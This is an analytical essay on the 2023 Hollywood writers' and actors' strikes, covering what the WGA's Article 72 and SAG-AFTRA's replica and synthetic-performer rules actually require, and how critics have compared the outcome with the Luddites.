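# The 2023 Hollywood strikes and their AI clauses as a labor precedent on automation

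## How AI became an issue in the 2023 strikes

The unions of American film and television writers and actors went on strike in 2023, the writers on May 2 and the actors on July 14. Both wanted more money, largely because streaming had changed how their members earned a living. Both also wanted rules on generative AI, software that produces text, images, voices or video, and both got such rules in their contracts. The settlement has since become a reference point in arguments about automation. The journalist Brian Merchant sees the writers' contract as a modern success for the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, and others cite the settlement as a model for trades far from Hollywood. How good a model it is depends partly on what the unions asked for and how much of the dispute was about AI.

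### Bargaining with a whole industry

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) is two allied unions, West and East, which negotiate and strike together. SAG-AFTRA was formed in 2012 when the Screen Actors Guild merged with the American Federation of Television and Radio Artists. By its count, it has about 160,000 members, including announcers and broadcast journalists. Both unions bargain with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP) rather than with each studio separately. The AMPTP represents Amazon, Apple, Disney, NBCUniversal, Netflix, Paramount, Sony and Warner Bros. Discovery, among others (SAG-AFTRA, 2023), and each union has one contract that binds them all. The writers' contract, the Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA), usually lasts three years and sets minimums for pay, residuals (further payments when a studio reuses a work) and working terms. Writers with more leverage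 negotiate better terms.

This arrangement suits a demand about technology because a rule in the MBA reaches every large studio on the same day, so a company that accepts it gives no advantage to a rival. If talks fail, the union can strike the whole industry at once. When the actors walked out, the AMPTP (2023) said that studios "cannot operate without the performers." But the union also has to satisfy companies with quite different businesses, all represented by one negotiator. In September the WGA (2023) told members that some companies could already see a path to a deal and others could not. The AMPTP (2023) denied any split and said its members were "aligned."

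### The writers' demand

The guild's work on AI predates ChatGPT. In *My history with AI*, John August (2023), a screenwriter on the WGA's negotiating committee, dated the first conversations with guild staff to July 2022, four months before OpenAI released the chatbot. They discussed how the contract's existing definitions would apply to machine-written text. A committee of the western guild's board then studied the question, and its recommendation went into the "pattern of demands," the list of aims that the union puts to its members before talks open. AI takes up only one line of the list reproduced in TheWrap's *Writers Guild Presents Pattern of Demands for Studio Contract to Members*, under professional standards, between a demand about option contracts and one about discrimination. Many of the other demands repeated those of 2020.

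By May 1, when the old contract expired, that line had become three proposed prohibitions. The WGA (2023) summarized them in a table of proposals and offers: on projects under the MBA, AI would not be allowed to write or rewrite literary material, AI output could not serve as source material, and nobody could use members' work to train AI. "Literary material" is the contract's term for writing, such as scripts and treatments, that earns a writer pay, credit and rights. "Source material" is an existing work, such as a novel, that a script is based on.

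The writers' practical worries were mostly about these definitions. A studio executive might ask a chatbot for "a heist movie set in Beijing," an example from Fortune (2023) in the first week of the strike, and get back a rough draft. The studio could then hire a writer to fix it for less than it would pay for a script from scratch. The writer's work would be a rewrite if the chatbot's draft counted as literary material, but an adaptation if it counted as source material. Adaptations carry different payment terms, especially for residuals. Understanding AI's *Hollywood writers strike to keep AI out of their industry* reports August's view that AI output is no more source material than a Wikipedia article is, and quotes him as saying, "That's the crux of what we're negotiating."

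Danny Strong, creator of the series *Dopesick*, told Fortune that ChatGPT was a terrible writer, for now. Even a terrible AI draft would have cut the next writer's fee if the contract recognized it as a draft. By the studios' own figures, a writer earned more than $41,000 for a one-hour television script. On the picket line outside Universal, the television writer Lanett Tachel told Iowa Public Radio (2023), "We're not here to rewrite a machine," but added that writers were not against using the technology if the two sides could find a reasonable way.

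That last remark does not fit easily with the guild's table, which reads as a ban. August's description of the same proposal, published on May 19, is milder. In his account, the proposal would ensure that AI-generated material is not "considered" literary or source material, so a studio could generate whatever it liked but would not get the saving. Even the guild's opening position therefore had two versions, a strict one and one that only defined what counts as literary or source material, and the final contract adopted the definition.

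### "A lot more discussion"

The studios rejected the proposal and offered annual meetings to discuss advances in technology. August recalled that they made no counter-offer, but the guild's own table lists the offer of meetings. He wrote that studio negotiators said the technology was new and that they were not inclined to limit their ability to use it. Fortune (2023) later reported that they had wanted to leave the subject until 2026, when the next contract would be due.

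In public the alliance made a more careful case. AMPTP's *Read the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producer Positions* (2023), issued two days into the strike, argued that AI raised hard legal and creative questions and needed "a lot more discussion." It said writers wanted to use the tools without changing how credits work, which was complicated because AI material cannot be copyrighted. It added that the existing agreement already excluded any "corporate or impersonal purveyor" of literary material from its definition of a writer, so a chatbot could not receive a writing credit. The point about credit is fair, but a rule that software cannot be a writer does not settle whether its output can be source material, or what a person should earn for reworking it.

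Delay was reasonable for a company that did not yet know how it would want to use AI. The same uncertainty gave the guild a reason to act, because an MBA without AI terms would have left writers with no new protection for three years while the software improved. August said the contract happened to come up just before use of the tools became widespread, and that the advance from the first ChatGPT to GPT-4 made it plain that the guild could not wait. The studios' refusal probably did as much as ChatGPT to make AI an issue, since writers could take the studios' wish to keep their options open as a sign that they already had uses in mind. By June, Variety's *Studio Transparency Will Be Critical To Resolving WGA Fight Over AI* (2023) was calling AI "a central issue" in the talks.

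### Pay, staffing and streaming

Central, but not dominant. AI is the last open item in the guild's May 1 table, after some two pages of disputes about money and jobs. The main ones were these:

| Issue | WGA proposal | AMPTP offer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly rises in minimum pay | 6%, 5%, 5% | 4%, 3%, 2% |
| Writers per series | At least 6 before a series order; after it, up to 12 depending on episodes | Rejected, no counter |
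| Length of employment | At least 10 weeks before an order; 3 weeks per episode after it | Rejected, no counter |
| Streaming residuals | Extra payment for programs with more viewers, and disclosure of views | Rejected, no counter |
| AI | No AI writing, source material or training | Rejected; annual meetings |
| Estimated value to writers | $429 million a year | $86 million a year |

The guild listed seven proposals that the studios had rejected without a counteroffer. AI was not among them, since the AMPTP had offered meetings on it. The AMPTP had responded similarly to a demand about unpaid screenplay work, proposing meetings to educate executives.

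The alliance valued its offer on minimum pay at about $97 million a year, while the guild valued it at $41 million. It called the staffing proposal a hiring quota that would force studios to employ writers "whether they're needed for the creative process or not," and pointed out that some shows have a single author. It also denied that television writing had become gig work, noting that the median job on a streaming series lasted 20 to 24 weeks and paid a staff writer at least $91,000.

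For more than three months the two sides exchanged no full proposals. On August 11 the AMPTP made a new offer, and eleven days later it published the details. The AMPTP (2023) described the offer as having "unprecedented terms" on generative AI, data transparency and minimum staffing. LAist reported that the guild called the publicity an attempt "not to bargain, but to jam us." The WGA (2023) told members that the counteroffer was "neither nothing, nor nearly enough." The guild estimated that its remaining demands would cost Disney $72 million a year, less than 0.1% of the company's revenue, and Netflix $65 million, about 0.2%.

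The two sides had already traded draft proposals on AI on August 16 and 17, before the AMPTP published its offer. The AMPTP later said, "On many issues, AI among them, we are close," and that it had guaranteed that AI would not affect writers' pay, credit or separated rights (rights the writer of an original work keeps after selling the script). It named staffing as the obstacle. This is one party's account, and the guild still complained of loopholes in the offer. But if it is even roughly right, the studios conceded AI rules in principle while still resisting a minimum number of jobs. That would make sense, because a staffing minimum costs money every week, while a rule about AI-written drafts cost little in 2023, when those drafts were poor.

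The final deal, which the WGA (2023) valued at $233 million a year, included smaller staffing minimums than the guild had asked for and a bonus for widely watched streaming programs. The writers would probably have struck in 2023 even if ChatGPT had never appeared. It is much less certain that they would have won AI terms without the other disputes that led them to strike.

### The actors and the scans

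SAG-AFTRA opened its own talks on June 7 with a strike authorization backed by 98 percent of voters. Its contract expired on July 12, after a short extension, and its leaders called a strike the next day. SAG-AFTRA noted that the two unions had last been on strike together in 1960. The union named AI as one of three core issues, along with minimum pay and a share of streaming revenue. The AMPTP offered a 5 percent increase in minimum pay in the first year, where the union wanted 11 percent, and refused the revenue share outright. In its *Statement from the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers* (2023) of July 17, the AMPTP valued the package that the actors had turned down at more than $1 billion over three years.

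The actors' demands on AI differed from the writers'. The actors asked for informed consent and fair pay whenever a studio made a digital replica (a computer-made copy of a real performer's voice or likeness) or used AI to change a performance substantially. They did not try to keep the technology out, and some famous members stood to make good money by licensing their likenesses.

The dispute that drew the most attention concerned background actors, the lowest-paid people on set. At the press conference announcing the strike, the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said the studios had proposed to scan background actors, pay them for one day, and then own the scan and reuse it in any production "for the rest of eternity," without the actors' consent or further pay. The alliance replied the same day in AMPTP's *Statement From Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers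 Regarding False Claim* (2023), which said its current proposal let a company use an extra's replica only in the film the extra was hired for. Any other use required consent and new bargaining, with a minimum payment. SAG-AFTRA's *We're Fighting for the Survival of Our Profession* (2023), dated July 17, repeated the charge but described the pay as "half a day's labor." A day later, AMPTP's *Statement from the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers* (2023) said the alliance had explicitly confirmed to the union that the consent requirement for later uses also covered background actors.

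Much of the dispute was about when consent had to be given. Variety reported that under the AMPTP's proposal a producer could obtain a background actor's consent "at the time of employment." An extra might then have to sign away future uses on the first morning, without knowing what they were, or lose the job. Crabtree-Ireland called that "fictional consent." *AMPTP Says It Agreed to SAG-AFTRA Demand for 'Informed Consent' on AI* recounts the alliance's answer that it had agreed verbally on July 12 that bargaining over reuse must happen at the time of use. Crabtree-Ireland stood by the original charge. The union may have been describing the written proposal at its worst, while the alliance was describing it with the verbal concession added. "No consent" overstated the case, but the union was right to press the point, because consent means little if a worker who refuses it goes home unpaid.

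Extras had reason to fear that studios would reuse their scans. Their pay vouchers from Central Casting, a large casting agency, already granted the production company all rights to their work "throughout the universe in perpetuity," in language adapted from the union's own contract. A separate clause required producers to bargain again before reusing a principal actor's footage in another production, but it did not cover background actors. Nobody had worried much about this until scanning began, because studios rarely had a use for old crowd footage. Prince Royal, an extra on *The Flash*, told Variety that he stood in a trailer among hundreds of cameras after hearing that anyone who refused would go home without pay. A woman told Capital & Main that she accepted a scan, on a day that paid $170, because she feared that productions would never call her again if she refused, but they never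 called her again anyway. These accounts are good evidence that extras were pressured to accept scanning, but they do not show that a studio used a scan in a second film. A visual-effects supervisor told CBS News that, in his experience, productions used scans only within the scene for which they made them.

### Settlement and votes

The writers settled first, reaching a tentative agreement on September 24. Their strike is listed as either 146 or 148 days long, depending on whether the count stops at that agreement or at the end of the strike. WGA's *Negotiations Update* (2023) of September 24 thanked members for enduring "the past 146 days," counting from May 2, and TheWrap's *WGA Reaches Deal With Studios After 146 Days on Strike* used the same figure. The update suspended picketing but told members they were still on strike. The leadership lifted the strike at 12:01 a.m. Pacific time on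 September 27, according to WGA's *Negotiations Update* (2023) of September 26, so the last full day was the 148th. The guild's summary of the deal and reports written after the strike ended give 148 days.

Members ratified the contract on October 9 by 8,435 votes to 90 (Stiehm and Cullen, 2023, *2023 MBA Ratified*). It was to run until May 1, 2026, so the conversation the studios had hoped to put off until 2026 would still take place then, but with AI terms already in the contract.

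The actors stayed on strike for six more weeks. *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) reports that their talks resumed on October 2 and collapsed on October 11. SAG-AFTRA told members that the companies had walked away and were refusing to protect performers from replacement by AI, to match inflation or to share streaming revenue. The two sides met again on October 24 and reached a deal on November 8. The strike ended at 12:01 the next morning, after 118 days according to SAG-AFTRA's *Voting Open* (2023). The two strikes overlapped for 75 days and together disrupted production for 191 days.

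The union had formally only suspended its strike, and SAG-AFTRA (2023) told members that the negotiating committee could resume it if they voted no. Members ratified the contract on December 5 by 78.33 percent to 21.67, on a turnout of 38.15 percent, so about three in ten members voted for it. Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA members easily ratify new contract after actors’ strike* (2023) called the result decisive. The approval rate was the second-highest since the 2012 merger, above 74 percent in 2020 and 76 percent in 2017, but well below the writers' 99 percent.

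## What the 2023 contracts say about AI

The writers' AI terms, a new Article 72 of the MBA, take up about three pages of the 2023 memorandum of agreement. The actors' AI terms are about fifteen pages long. Both unions also published summaries for their members, which in several places overstate what the contracts guarantee. The WGA warned in its summary that the memorandum controls wherever the two differ.

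### A definition of writing

Article 72, printed in WGA's *2023 MBA MOA* (2023), opens by describing generative AI as software that learns patterns from data and produces content from them. It names ChatGPT, Llama, Midjourney and Dall-E as examples and distinguishes them from "traditional AI," such as the tools behind computer-generated effects. Under the next paragraph, neither kind of AI is a writer because neither is a person, and text from either "shall not be considered literary material under this or any prior MBA." The rule therefore also excludes AI text under contracts from before 2023.

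The contract paragraph is a definition, so it does not prohibit a studio from having a chatbot write a script. The guild's summary nonetheless paraphrased it as "AI can't write or rewrite literary material," and LAist's *Writers Say AI Terms In WGA Deal Set Guardrails For The Industry* likewise reported that AI could not be used as a writer.

On its own, the definition might even have hurt writers. Separated rights go to the writer of an original story, and WGA's *Theatrical Separated Rights* explains that a story is not original if it builds on published work or on material from outside the guild's jurisdiction. If a chatbot's plot is not literary material, it looks very much like outside material. A studio could then have treated a writer who built on that plot as an adapter, as the guild had feared.

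Paragraph C applies when a company gives a writer unpublished AI text and tells the writer to base a script on it. The company must disclose where the text came from. The text does not count as assigned material (material the company supplies for the writer to work from) when the company calculates pay, or as source material when the guild decides credit. The writer also cannot lose separated rights because of it.

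Paragraph C covers only "unpublished" material, so it would not apply if a studio bought a published novel that a chatbot had written. The novel could presumably serve as source material like any other. Companies promised not to publish AI text "for the purposes of evading this provision," but the guild would have to prove that a company had that purpose.

### What an AI screenplay costs

In the first of the contract's two worked examples, a film studio generates a full screenplay with AI, gives it to a writer and asks for a rewrite. The comparison below assumes that, without paragraph C, the studio could have treated the AI draft as existing material.

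| | Without paragraph C | With paragraph C |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum fee | Rewrite | Full screenplay, plus an extra sum for working without assigned material |
| Story credit | "Screen Story," and only if the writer's story is substantially new | At least a shared "Story by" |
| Separated rights | Only with the "Screen Story" credit | Writer remains eligible |
| Next writer's minimum fee | Rewrite | Rewrite |

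The studio pays the same minimum as if it had asked for an original screenplay and supplied nothing. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* says "you would be treated as the first writer of the screenplay." Under the credit rules in WGA's *Appendix A*, the first writer of an original screenplay is guaranteed at least a shared story credit, which confers separated rights. These rights let the writer publish the script, stage it after a waiting period and collect payments for sequels. If nobody has made the film after five years, the writer gets a two-year window to buy the script back. The writer should also benefit from another 2023 gain, which guarantees a second paid step to any writer hired for a first draft at up to twice the minimum.

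In the contract's second example, a writer produces only the teleplay from an AI-generated story, but the company must still pay for both the story and the teleplay. For a streaming film with a budget of at least $30 million, the 2023 minimum for both was $100,000, and the company would owe all of it. Credit can be worth more than this fee, because such a film earned a residual of $216,000 over three years on the largest services.

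An AI draft doesn't reduce the first writer's minimum fee, but a studio may still get a script sooner, or persuade a well-paid writer to accept less above the minimum because a draft already exists. Television writers are often paid by the week, and Article 72 doesn't prevent a company from hiring fewer of them, or hiring them for fewer weeks, if software speeds up the work. The new staffing rules do limit such cuts. For example, they require at least five writers for a season of seven to twelve episodes unless one person writes them all. A showrunner who would once have hired eight writers could hire five and use AI, provided the company agreed.

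### Who may choose to use AI

A writer needs the company's consent to use generative AI and must follow its policies, including those on privacy and copyright. The company can refuse, for instance because AI text might weaken its copyright in the script. The same policies apply when the company buys a finished script from a professional writer.

If the company agrees to a writer's use of AI, whatever the writer produces with it is literary material, including any text taken directly from the software. A chatbot draft that the studio commissions has no standing under the contract. A writer working at the minimum rates is paid the same even if AI shortens the work.

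A company may not make it a condition of employment that a writer use a program to generate literary material, though it may require other programs, such as a plagiarism checker. This ban on requiring generative programs is the clearest prohibition in Article 72, but it is narrow, because paragraph C expressly provides for a company instructing a writer to work from an AI draft. A writer can therefore refuse to use ChatGPT to write a screenplay, but has no right under Article 72 to refuse to rewrite one that ChatGPT generated. The picketer who said that writers were not there to rewrite a machine can still be assigned that work, but must receive full pay and be told that the draft is AI-generated.

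The unions and studios could also disagree about what the contract requires employers to disclose. WGA's *Writers and Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for members, lists AI-generated notes among the required disclosures. The contract's disclosure rule covers written material that the writer must use "as the basis for writing literary material." Some notes would fit that description, especially if they rewrote the plot, but a studio could argue that ordinary comments on a finished draft do not.

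### Training

The writers' guild proposed a ban on using its members' work to train AI. In paragraph F of the contract, the two sides instead agreed that the law is uncertain and reserved their rights. They can still dispute whether such training infringes rights the writers kept.

The wording reflects the writers' weak legal position. August, speaking for the western guild soon after the strike, explained that studios own the copyright in scripts because writers produce them as works made for hire. Writers instead have contractual rights that the union has negotiated over decades. Paragraph F therefore gives the example of a writer with reserved rights under Article 16.B, which WGA's *Understanding Separated Rights* identifies as the article on television. Those rights include taking a series idea to another company if the first one does not make the series in time. The guild could argue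 that a writer who keeps such rights has also kept the right to decide about training. Nothing in the 2023 contract would settle that argument for an arbitrator, and the 2026 agreement added only a duty to notify the guild of certain training licenses.

The actors did no better than the writers. Their contract provides for regular meetings to discuss "appropriate remuneration, if any" for using recorded performances to train systems that create synthetic performers (AI-generated characters that resemble no identifiable actor). SAG-AFTRA told members in its *FAQs on AI* that an outright ban "was not something that we could achieve in this round." The union believed it had kept the right to object, but unlike the writers, it did not get this in writing.

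Both unions can also require each company to meet with them at least twice a year, under confidentiality agreements, to discuss its current and planned use of generative AI. In May, the studios had offered the writers only one meeting a year, on a less useful subject. Companies still don't have to change their plans if the union objects.

### Replicas and altered performances

A screenwriter can be paid for a page regardless of who drafted it, but a studio might reuse an actor's face and voice after the actor has finished working. SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023) therefore relies on consent as well as pay. Its rules on likenesses depend on how the company made the copy, where it uses the copy, and whether the person was a principal performer or an extra.

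| Use | Consent and notice | Pay | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replica made with a performer's participation, same production | 48 hours' notice of the scan; signed consent to scan and use | Day rate for the days of work replaced, plus any residuals | Work already covered by the performer's pay; scenes also performed in person |
| Same replica, another production | New signed consent, normally at the time of use | Negotiated, from the day-performer minimum up | Consent at hiring for named films in a series |
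| Replica made independently | Signed consent before use | Negotiated, no minimum | Uses protected by the First Amendment |
| Extra's replica, same production | 48 hours' notice of the scan; signed consent to scan and use | Pay for the scan day covers use; principal's rate for a principal role | "Tiling," or duplicating a crowd |
| Extra's replica, another production | New signed consent, never at hiring | Negotiated, from the extra's daily minimum up | No exception for film series |
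| Digital alteration of a performance | Signed consent to the described change | No general fee; an extra made to speak becomes a day performer | Routine post-production, dubbing, edits for particular markets |

If a company hires someone less than 48 hours before the scan, it must give notice at hiring. To use a replica, the company must give the performer a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use and get consent that the performer signs or initials separately from the standard terms. The company does not need this consent if the result remains "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded." SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101* describes this as an exception for minor changes, which is the natural reading if a company adjusts a scene the actor has already played. But because of the "and/or," a producer could argue that a scene that follows the script needs no consent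 even if the actor never performed it.

The pay rule for principal performers resembles the writers' rule. In the contract's example, an actor is hired for one day, and the actor's replica then fills a role that would once have gone to someone hired by the week. The company must pay the actor for the number of days the actor would have needed to perform the scenes in person. The company estimates that number itself, in good faith and using objective criteria, and can ignore overtime, meal breaks and rest periods. It also saves whatever it would have spent on keeping the actor on set, so using the replica is cheaper even though the company still pays the actor's daily wage.

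The highest-paid performers, who work under Schedule F, get no automatic extra fee for use of a replica, but they still have the right to consent and can negotiate payment themselves. Schedule F covers performers paid above a set amount per production, which SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023) gives as $65,000 for cinema films, rising to $80,000 one year after ratification. The replica and alteration rules do not cover performance-capture actors, whose movements drive digital characters.

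An independently created replica might come from old footage rather than a scan of the actor. The actor must agree and can negotiate payment, but the contract sets no minimum. The rule covers only replicas that play a character, not those that appear as the actor, and its First Amendment exception allows some uses in satire, docudrama and biography.

For extras, the contract settles much of the July dispute about scans. A studio can no longer obtain consent to use an extra's replica in other productions on the day it hires the extra. It must ask later, for a particular use, so an extra who refuses cannot lose the original job. Asked in its FAQ whether a producer could decline to hire someone who refused the initial scan, the union answered, "The short answer is yes." It argued that producers had long made scanning a condition of work, and that performers would now at least know beforehand.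 That is a real improvement over finding out on set, but it does not remove the pressure to agree. The employer also owns the replica, though the consent rules restrict how it may use it.

Extras also got a protection that principal performers did not. Studios may not use replicas in place of the extras they must hire under union terms for a scene, or to avoid hiring the person they scanned. Beyond the required number of extras, a studio can add as many replicas as it wants, provided it has any consent the contract requires. The day's pay for the scan covers the replica's use in ordinary crowd scenes in the same film.

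The exceptions that let a studio alter a performance without consent are broad. A studio can change timing, pitch or clothing, make "an adjustment in dialogue or narration," and match an actor's lips to a foreign language. Footnotes limit two other exceptions to changes that meet stricter broadcasting standards or get a rating for a wider audience, so a studio can use them to tone a performance down but not to make it more explicit. It is less clear how much new dialogue counts as an "adjustment."

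### Characters based on nobody

The actors' contract defines a synthetic performer as a digitally created character that looks like a real person but not any identifiable one, has no human voice actor, and fills a role for which the production has employed nobody. If a studio uses one in a human role that a union performer would otherwise have played, it must notify SAG-AFTRA and give the union a chance to bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any." Non-human characters are exempt, since studios had created them digitally for years.

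This gives the union less power than performers have over their own replicas. An actor can withhold consent, while the union can only demand good-faith talks, in which the companies don't have to agree to anything. The rule's phrase "if any" also allows for no payment at all. The FAQ defended the clause by saying that companies would otherwise have been free to replace actors without notifying anyone. At the time, the union knew of no widespread plan to do so.

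A studio needs an individual actor's consent in one case, when it prompts a system with the actor's name and a facial feature and the resulting character has recognizably that actor's eyes, nose, mouth or ears. The studio must also bargain with the actor. If it combines several actors' features, it must ask each of them. The requirement depends on the prompt, so a studio that obtained a similar nose by describing its shape, without a name, would appear to avoid it.

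### Banned, priced or left open

The contracts ban few uses of AI outright. A company may not force a writer to generate script text with AI, publish AI text to evade the pay rules, or replace the required extras with replicas. It also may not obtain an extra's consent for future productions at the time of hiring. Most other restricted uses are allowed with signed consent, payment or both. SAG-AFTRA said in its FAQ that its goal had been "to put guardrails around AI, not wholly ban it," and added that labor law limits what a union can insist on bargaining about. A union can insist on bargaining over wages and working conditions, but it can bargain over other subjects only if the employer is willing. The union thought AI fell partly into each category.

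If a company ignores the actors' right of consent, claims go to arbitration, where "remedies shall be limited to monetary damages" for replicas, alterations and synthetic performers. Under these sections, an arbitrator could order a studio to pay for an unauthorized replica but not to remove the scene. Article 72 contains no such limit for writers.

The contracts leave more unresolved than is apparent from the unions' summaries. Neither settles whether studios may train AI on members' work, and the actors' contract sets no specific payment for using a synthetic performer. Article 72 of the writers' contract protects a writer's fee once a company hires one, but it doesn't require the company to hire a writer for a film. In 2023, a studio that wanted a usable script had to hire a person, and the clause then made it pay that person as the first writer. If a studio could shoot a chatbot's draft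 unchanged, it would have no first writer to pay.

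## The Luddite reading and its critics

Merchant (2023), in *The writers’ strike was the first workplace battle between humans and AI*, declared that the humans had won barely a day after the tentative deal, though he admitted that details were scarce. In The Star's reprint, *Humans vs AI*, he attributes the victory to smart organizing, the actors' support and blunders by studio executives, but most of all to the fact that the writers "refused to let bosses use Artificial Intelligence to exploit them."

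Merchant had been making this argument since May. For *Your boss wants AI to replace you* (Los Angeles Times, 2023), he went to the picket line outside 20th Century Studios, where a writer, Matt Nicholas, told him that executives were already describing AI scripts as the future, with writers hired to fix them. Merchant concluded that the software threatened writers' bargaining position more than it threatened to replace them. He also argued that the companies selling it gained by making it seem inevitable, because workers who believed that would not resist. He wrote that the strike gave workers in other trades a model for responding.

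### What the Luddites wanted

Merchant's *Blood in the Machine*, a history of the Luddites, came out that autumn. In LAist's *'Blood In The Machine' Connects Hollywood Workers Fight Against AI*, an interview from the last weeks of the actors' strike, he describes the Luddites as skilled cloth workers who used machinery every day, mostly at home or in small shops. He rejects the usual picture of them as people who feared machines, and says they objected to how a handful of factory owners used them.

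*A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), discusses the wide frame. A knitter on an ordinary frame made a stocking in one piece. The wide frame quickly produced pieces that had to be stitched together, and the seams soon gave way, but a less skilled worker could run it. It was a modest technical advance, and owners valued it mainly because it let them pay less for labor.

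The law required a seven-year apprenticeship and set standards for the goods. Owners ignored these rules, and the cloth workers asked Parliament for ten years to enforce them. Parliament scrapped the rules instead. Workers could not legally form unions, so when a depression came and the owners sped up automation, the workers broke machines. Merchant says in Scientific American's *What the Luddites Can Teach Us about AI* that this worked for about six months. Some wages rose, and the workers regained some bargaining power. Then the government sent in tens of thousands of troops and hanged dozens of Luddites.

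Writers who defend the Luddites agree that they did not hate technology, but differ on what they wanted. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* stresses their fear about "who controlled the terms of technological change." Boma's *Yes, Hollywood writers are Luddites* describes narrower demands, citing Kevin Binfield, who edited a collection of Luddite writings. He says they wanted machines that made good cloth and were run by workers who had served an apprenticeship and earned decent wages. "Those were their only concerns," he says. The 2023 contract comes much closer to meeting those demands than to settling who controls the technology.

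### How well the parallel holds

The comparison is closest on pay. Wide frames and chatbots could both lower workers' wages without knitting or writing well. The minimum for rewriting a screenplay is just over a quarter of the minimum for an original one, according to Molly Kinder's Brookings report *Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI* (2024). In the Luddites' time, Merchant says, reformers proposed taxing the extra cloth that machines produced and spending part of the money on workers. Article 72 works a little like that tax, because a studio may use AI but has to give up the saving on the first writer's minimum fee.

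Merchant claimed much more than this. He told LAist that under the new contract "studios don't get to decide how to use AI," and that if anyone did, it would be the writers. He thought the Luddites would applaud. But a company can still commission an AI draft, assign a writer to rework it and forbid that writer to use AI. If Binfield is right about the Luddites' aims, they might still have applauded the contract, but as a rule about pay.

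The two groups also had different things to lose. The weavers and knitters in Merchant's history set their own hours and modified their own machinery, and the factory threatened that way of working. Screenwriters already worked for studios that owned their scripts. Their strike limited one new use of the power those studios had held for decades, and the contract did not change who owned the scripts.

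Unlike the Luddites, the writers could strike without risking prison, and the companies they faced had bargained with their union for years. Merchant told Scientific American that this was the crucial difference, and during the strikes he expected the writers to do better for that reason alone. In his view, the Luddites broke machines because they could not bargain, so the difference is one of means. He adds, following some historians, that their revolt helped start the reform movement that later won the right to form unions. This defense of the analogy is fair, but it makes almost any union that bargains over machinery Luddite, whether it wins a veto or only a pay rise.

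By 2026 Merchant had a stricter test. He told Jon Bateman of Carnegie that what matters is "the level of democracy that the worker has over the technology." He thought industrial societies had mostly failed this test, and that the best cases he had seen were union contracts. His example was the PEN Guild, a union of journalists at Politico, whose contract requires management to give notice of AI that would seriously affect their work and to leave time to deliberate. Hollywood's writers do less well on this test than on pay, because their guild can ask each company about its AI plans twice a year but cannot delay them.

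### Other uses of the case

In the strike's first week, the economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) asked whether studios could use AI to replace writers and "tilt the balance of power in their favor," or whether the software could remain a tool under workers' control. When the terms came out, Simon Johnson, who teaches at MIT, called them a "fantastic win for writers" in The Guardian's *How Hollywood writers triumphed over AI*.

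Much of the early praise credited the guild's contract with protections it does not contain. Adam Conover, a member of the guild's negotiating committee, told the Guardian that studios "cannot use AI to write scripts," but the contract has no such rule. The blog post *Mustapha Suleyman says we must "contain" future AI development* (2023) presents the strike as an example of the containment that Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had called for. It relies on a WIRED report that the contract protects writers from having their scripts used for training without their permission, which the contract also does not do.

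Tech Policy Press' *What the WGA Contract Tells Us About Workers Navigating AI* draws a more useful distinction between authority, an organization's imposition of AI from the top down, and agency, a worker's capacity to act and decide. On this reading, the contract protects writers' agency. This is wrong about the drafts that companies give writers, but largely right about the pages writers produce themselves. No company can make them generate script text with AI, although they need permission if they want to.

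Kinder makes the fullest case for the deal as a model in her Brookings report, for which she interviewed Hollywood writers in the months after the strike. She calls the deal both a precedent and a blueprint. Its value as a precedent is practical, since American employers can often refuse to bargain over technology and a union facing a refusal can now point to an industry that gave way. Kinder also thinks the pay rule improves the studios' incentives. A company that owes the full minimum whether or not it uses AI saves nothing on the fee by generating a bad draft, so it should use the software only where it makes the script better. That would discourage what the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call "so-so technology," which eliminates jobs without improving the work. But the rule removes only the saving on the minimum fee, and a mediocre draft might still save the studio money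 in other ways.

AI researchers have cited the strike as well. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, model a conflict between a movement that wants AI to assist people and one that wants it to replace them. The human side is split into *m* parts and its opponents into *n*. Each battle moves the front by one step, and the human side wins the conflict if it advances *n* steps before it falls back *m*. If the opponents are *s* times as strong in total, the odds against the human side in a single battle are *r* = *sm*/*n*, and its chance of winning overall (unless *r* is exactly 1) is

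(1 − *r*^*m*) / (1 − *r*^(*m*+*n*)).

By this formula, a united movement wins 60 percent of the time against opponents who are four times as strong but split into ten parts. If the movement splits in two, its chance falls to 39 percent, and if it splits into five, to about one in a thousand. In the model, people whose jobs AI has not yet affected must make a sacrifice now to help those whose jobs it has, and they stay out if they think the threat is small or the fight is hopeless.

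Park and Tegmark use the writers as an example. They think the guild probably won because its members acted early, and that its win helped set the tone for the actors' deal. As evidence of urgency, they quote Justine Bateman, a member of both unions, who said during the strike, "In three years, we won't have this kind of leverage." Her remark shows that some members felt the urgency, but the writers had enough grievances over pay and staffing to strike anyway. The actors' strike is also weak evidence of self-sacrificing solidarity, because the actors' own contract had expired. Park and Tegmark's more original suggestion is that if companies that generate video with AI are going to compete with Hollywood, the studios may have been fighting people who should have been their allies.

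### Did the union refuse a useful tool?

Techdirt's *The Writers' Strike Makes Sense; Their Demands About AI, However, Do Not* (2023) supported the strike on pay but called the guild "dead wrong about AI." A screenwriter may spend weeks or months on a plot, a synopsis and a list of story beats before writing any scenes. The article said ChatGPT could produce all of this in three minutes, but the writers' "own union won't let them use it." It compared the guild to the British print unions, which in 1986 struck for a year, without effect, against computers that let journalists typeset their own articles. It argued that if software can do a writer's job better, the job should disappear, because audiences will get better stories sooner. After the settlement, Rob Atkinson made a similar complaint in ITIF's *In Hollywood Writers Battle Against AI, Humans Win for Now* (2023), arguing that banning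 productive tools meant choosing stagnation.

The Luddite objection applies well to the guild's opening demands, if those are read as a ban, but poorly to the contract. With the company's consent, a writer can have ChatGPT draft a treatment in three minutes and still collect the full minimum for it. The dispute was over who would benefit from the time saved. One Techdirt reader replied that studios already hired half a dozen writers for four weeks to come up with ideas and then let them go, and that with AI they would keep them for only two weeks. Another proposed paying for the work delivered, no matter how few people delivered it, which is close to how Article 72 of the contract treats a screenplay.

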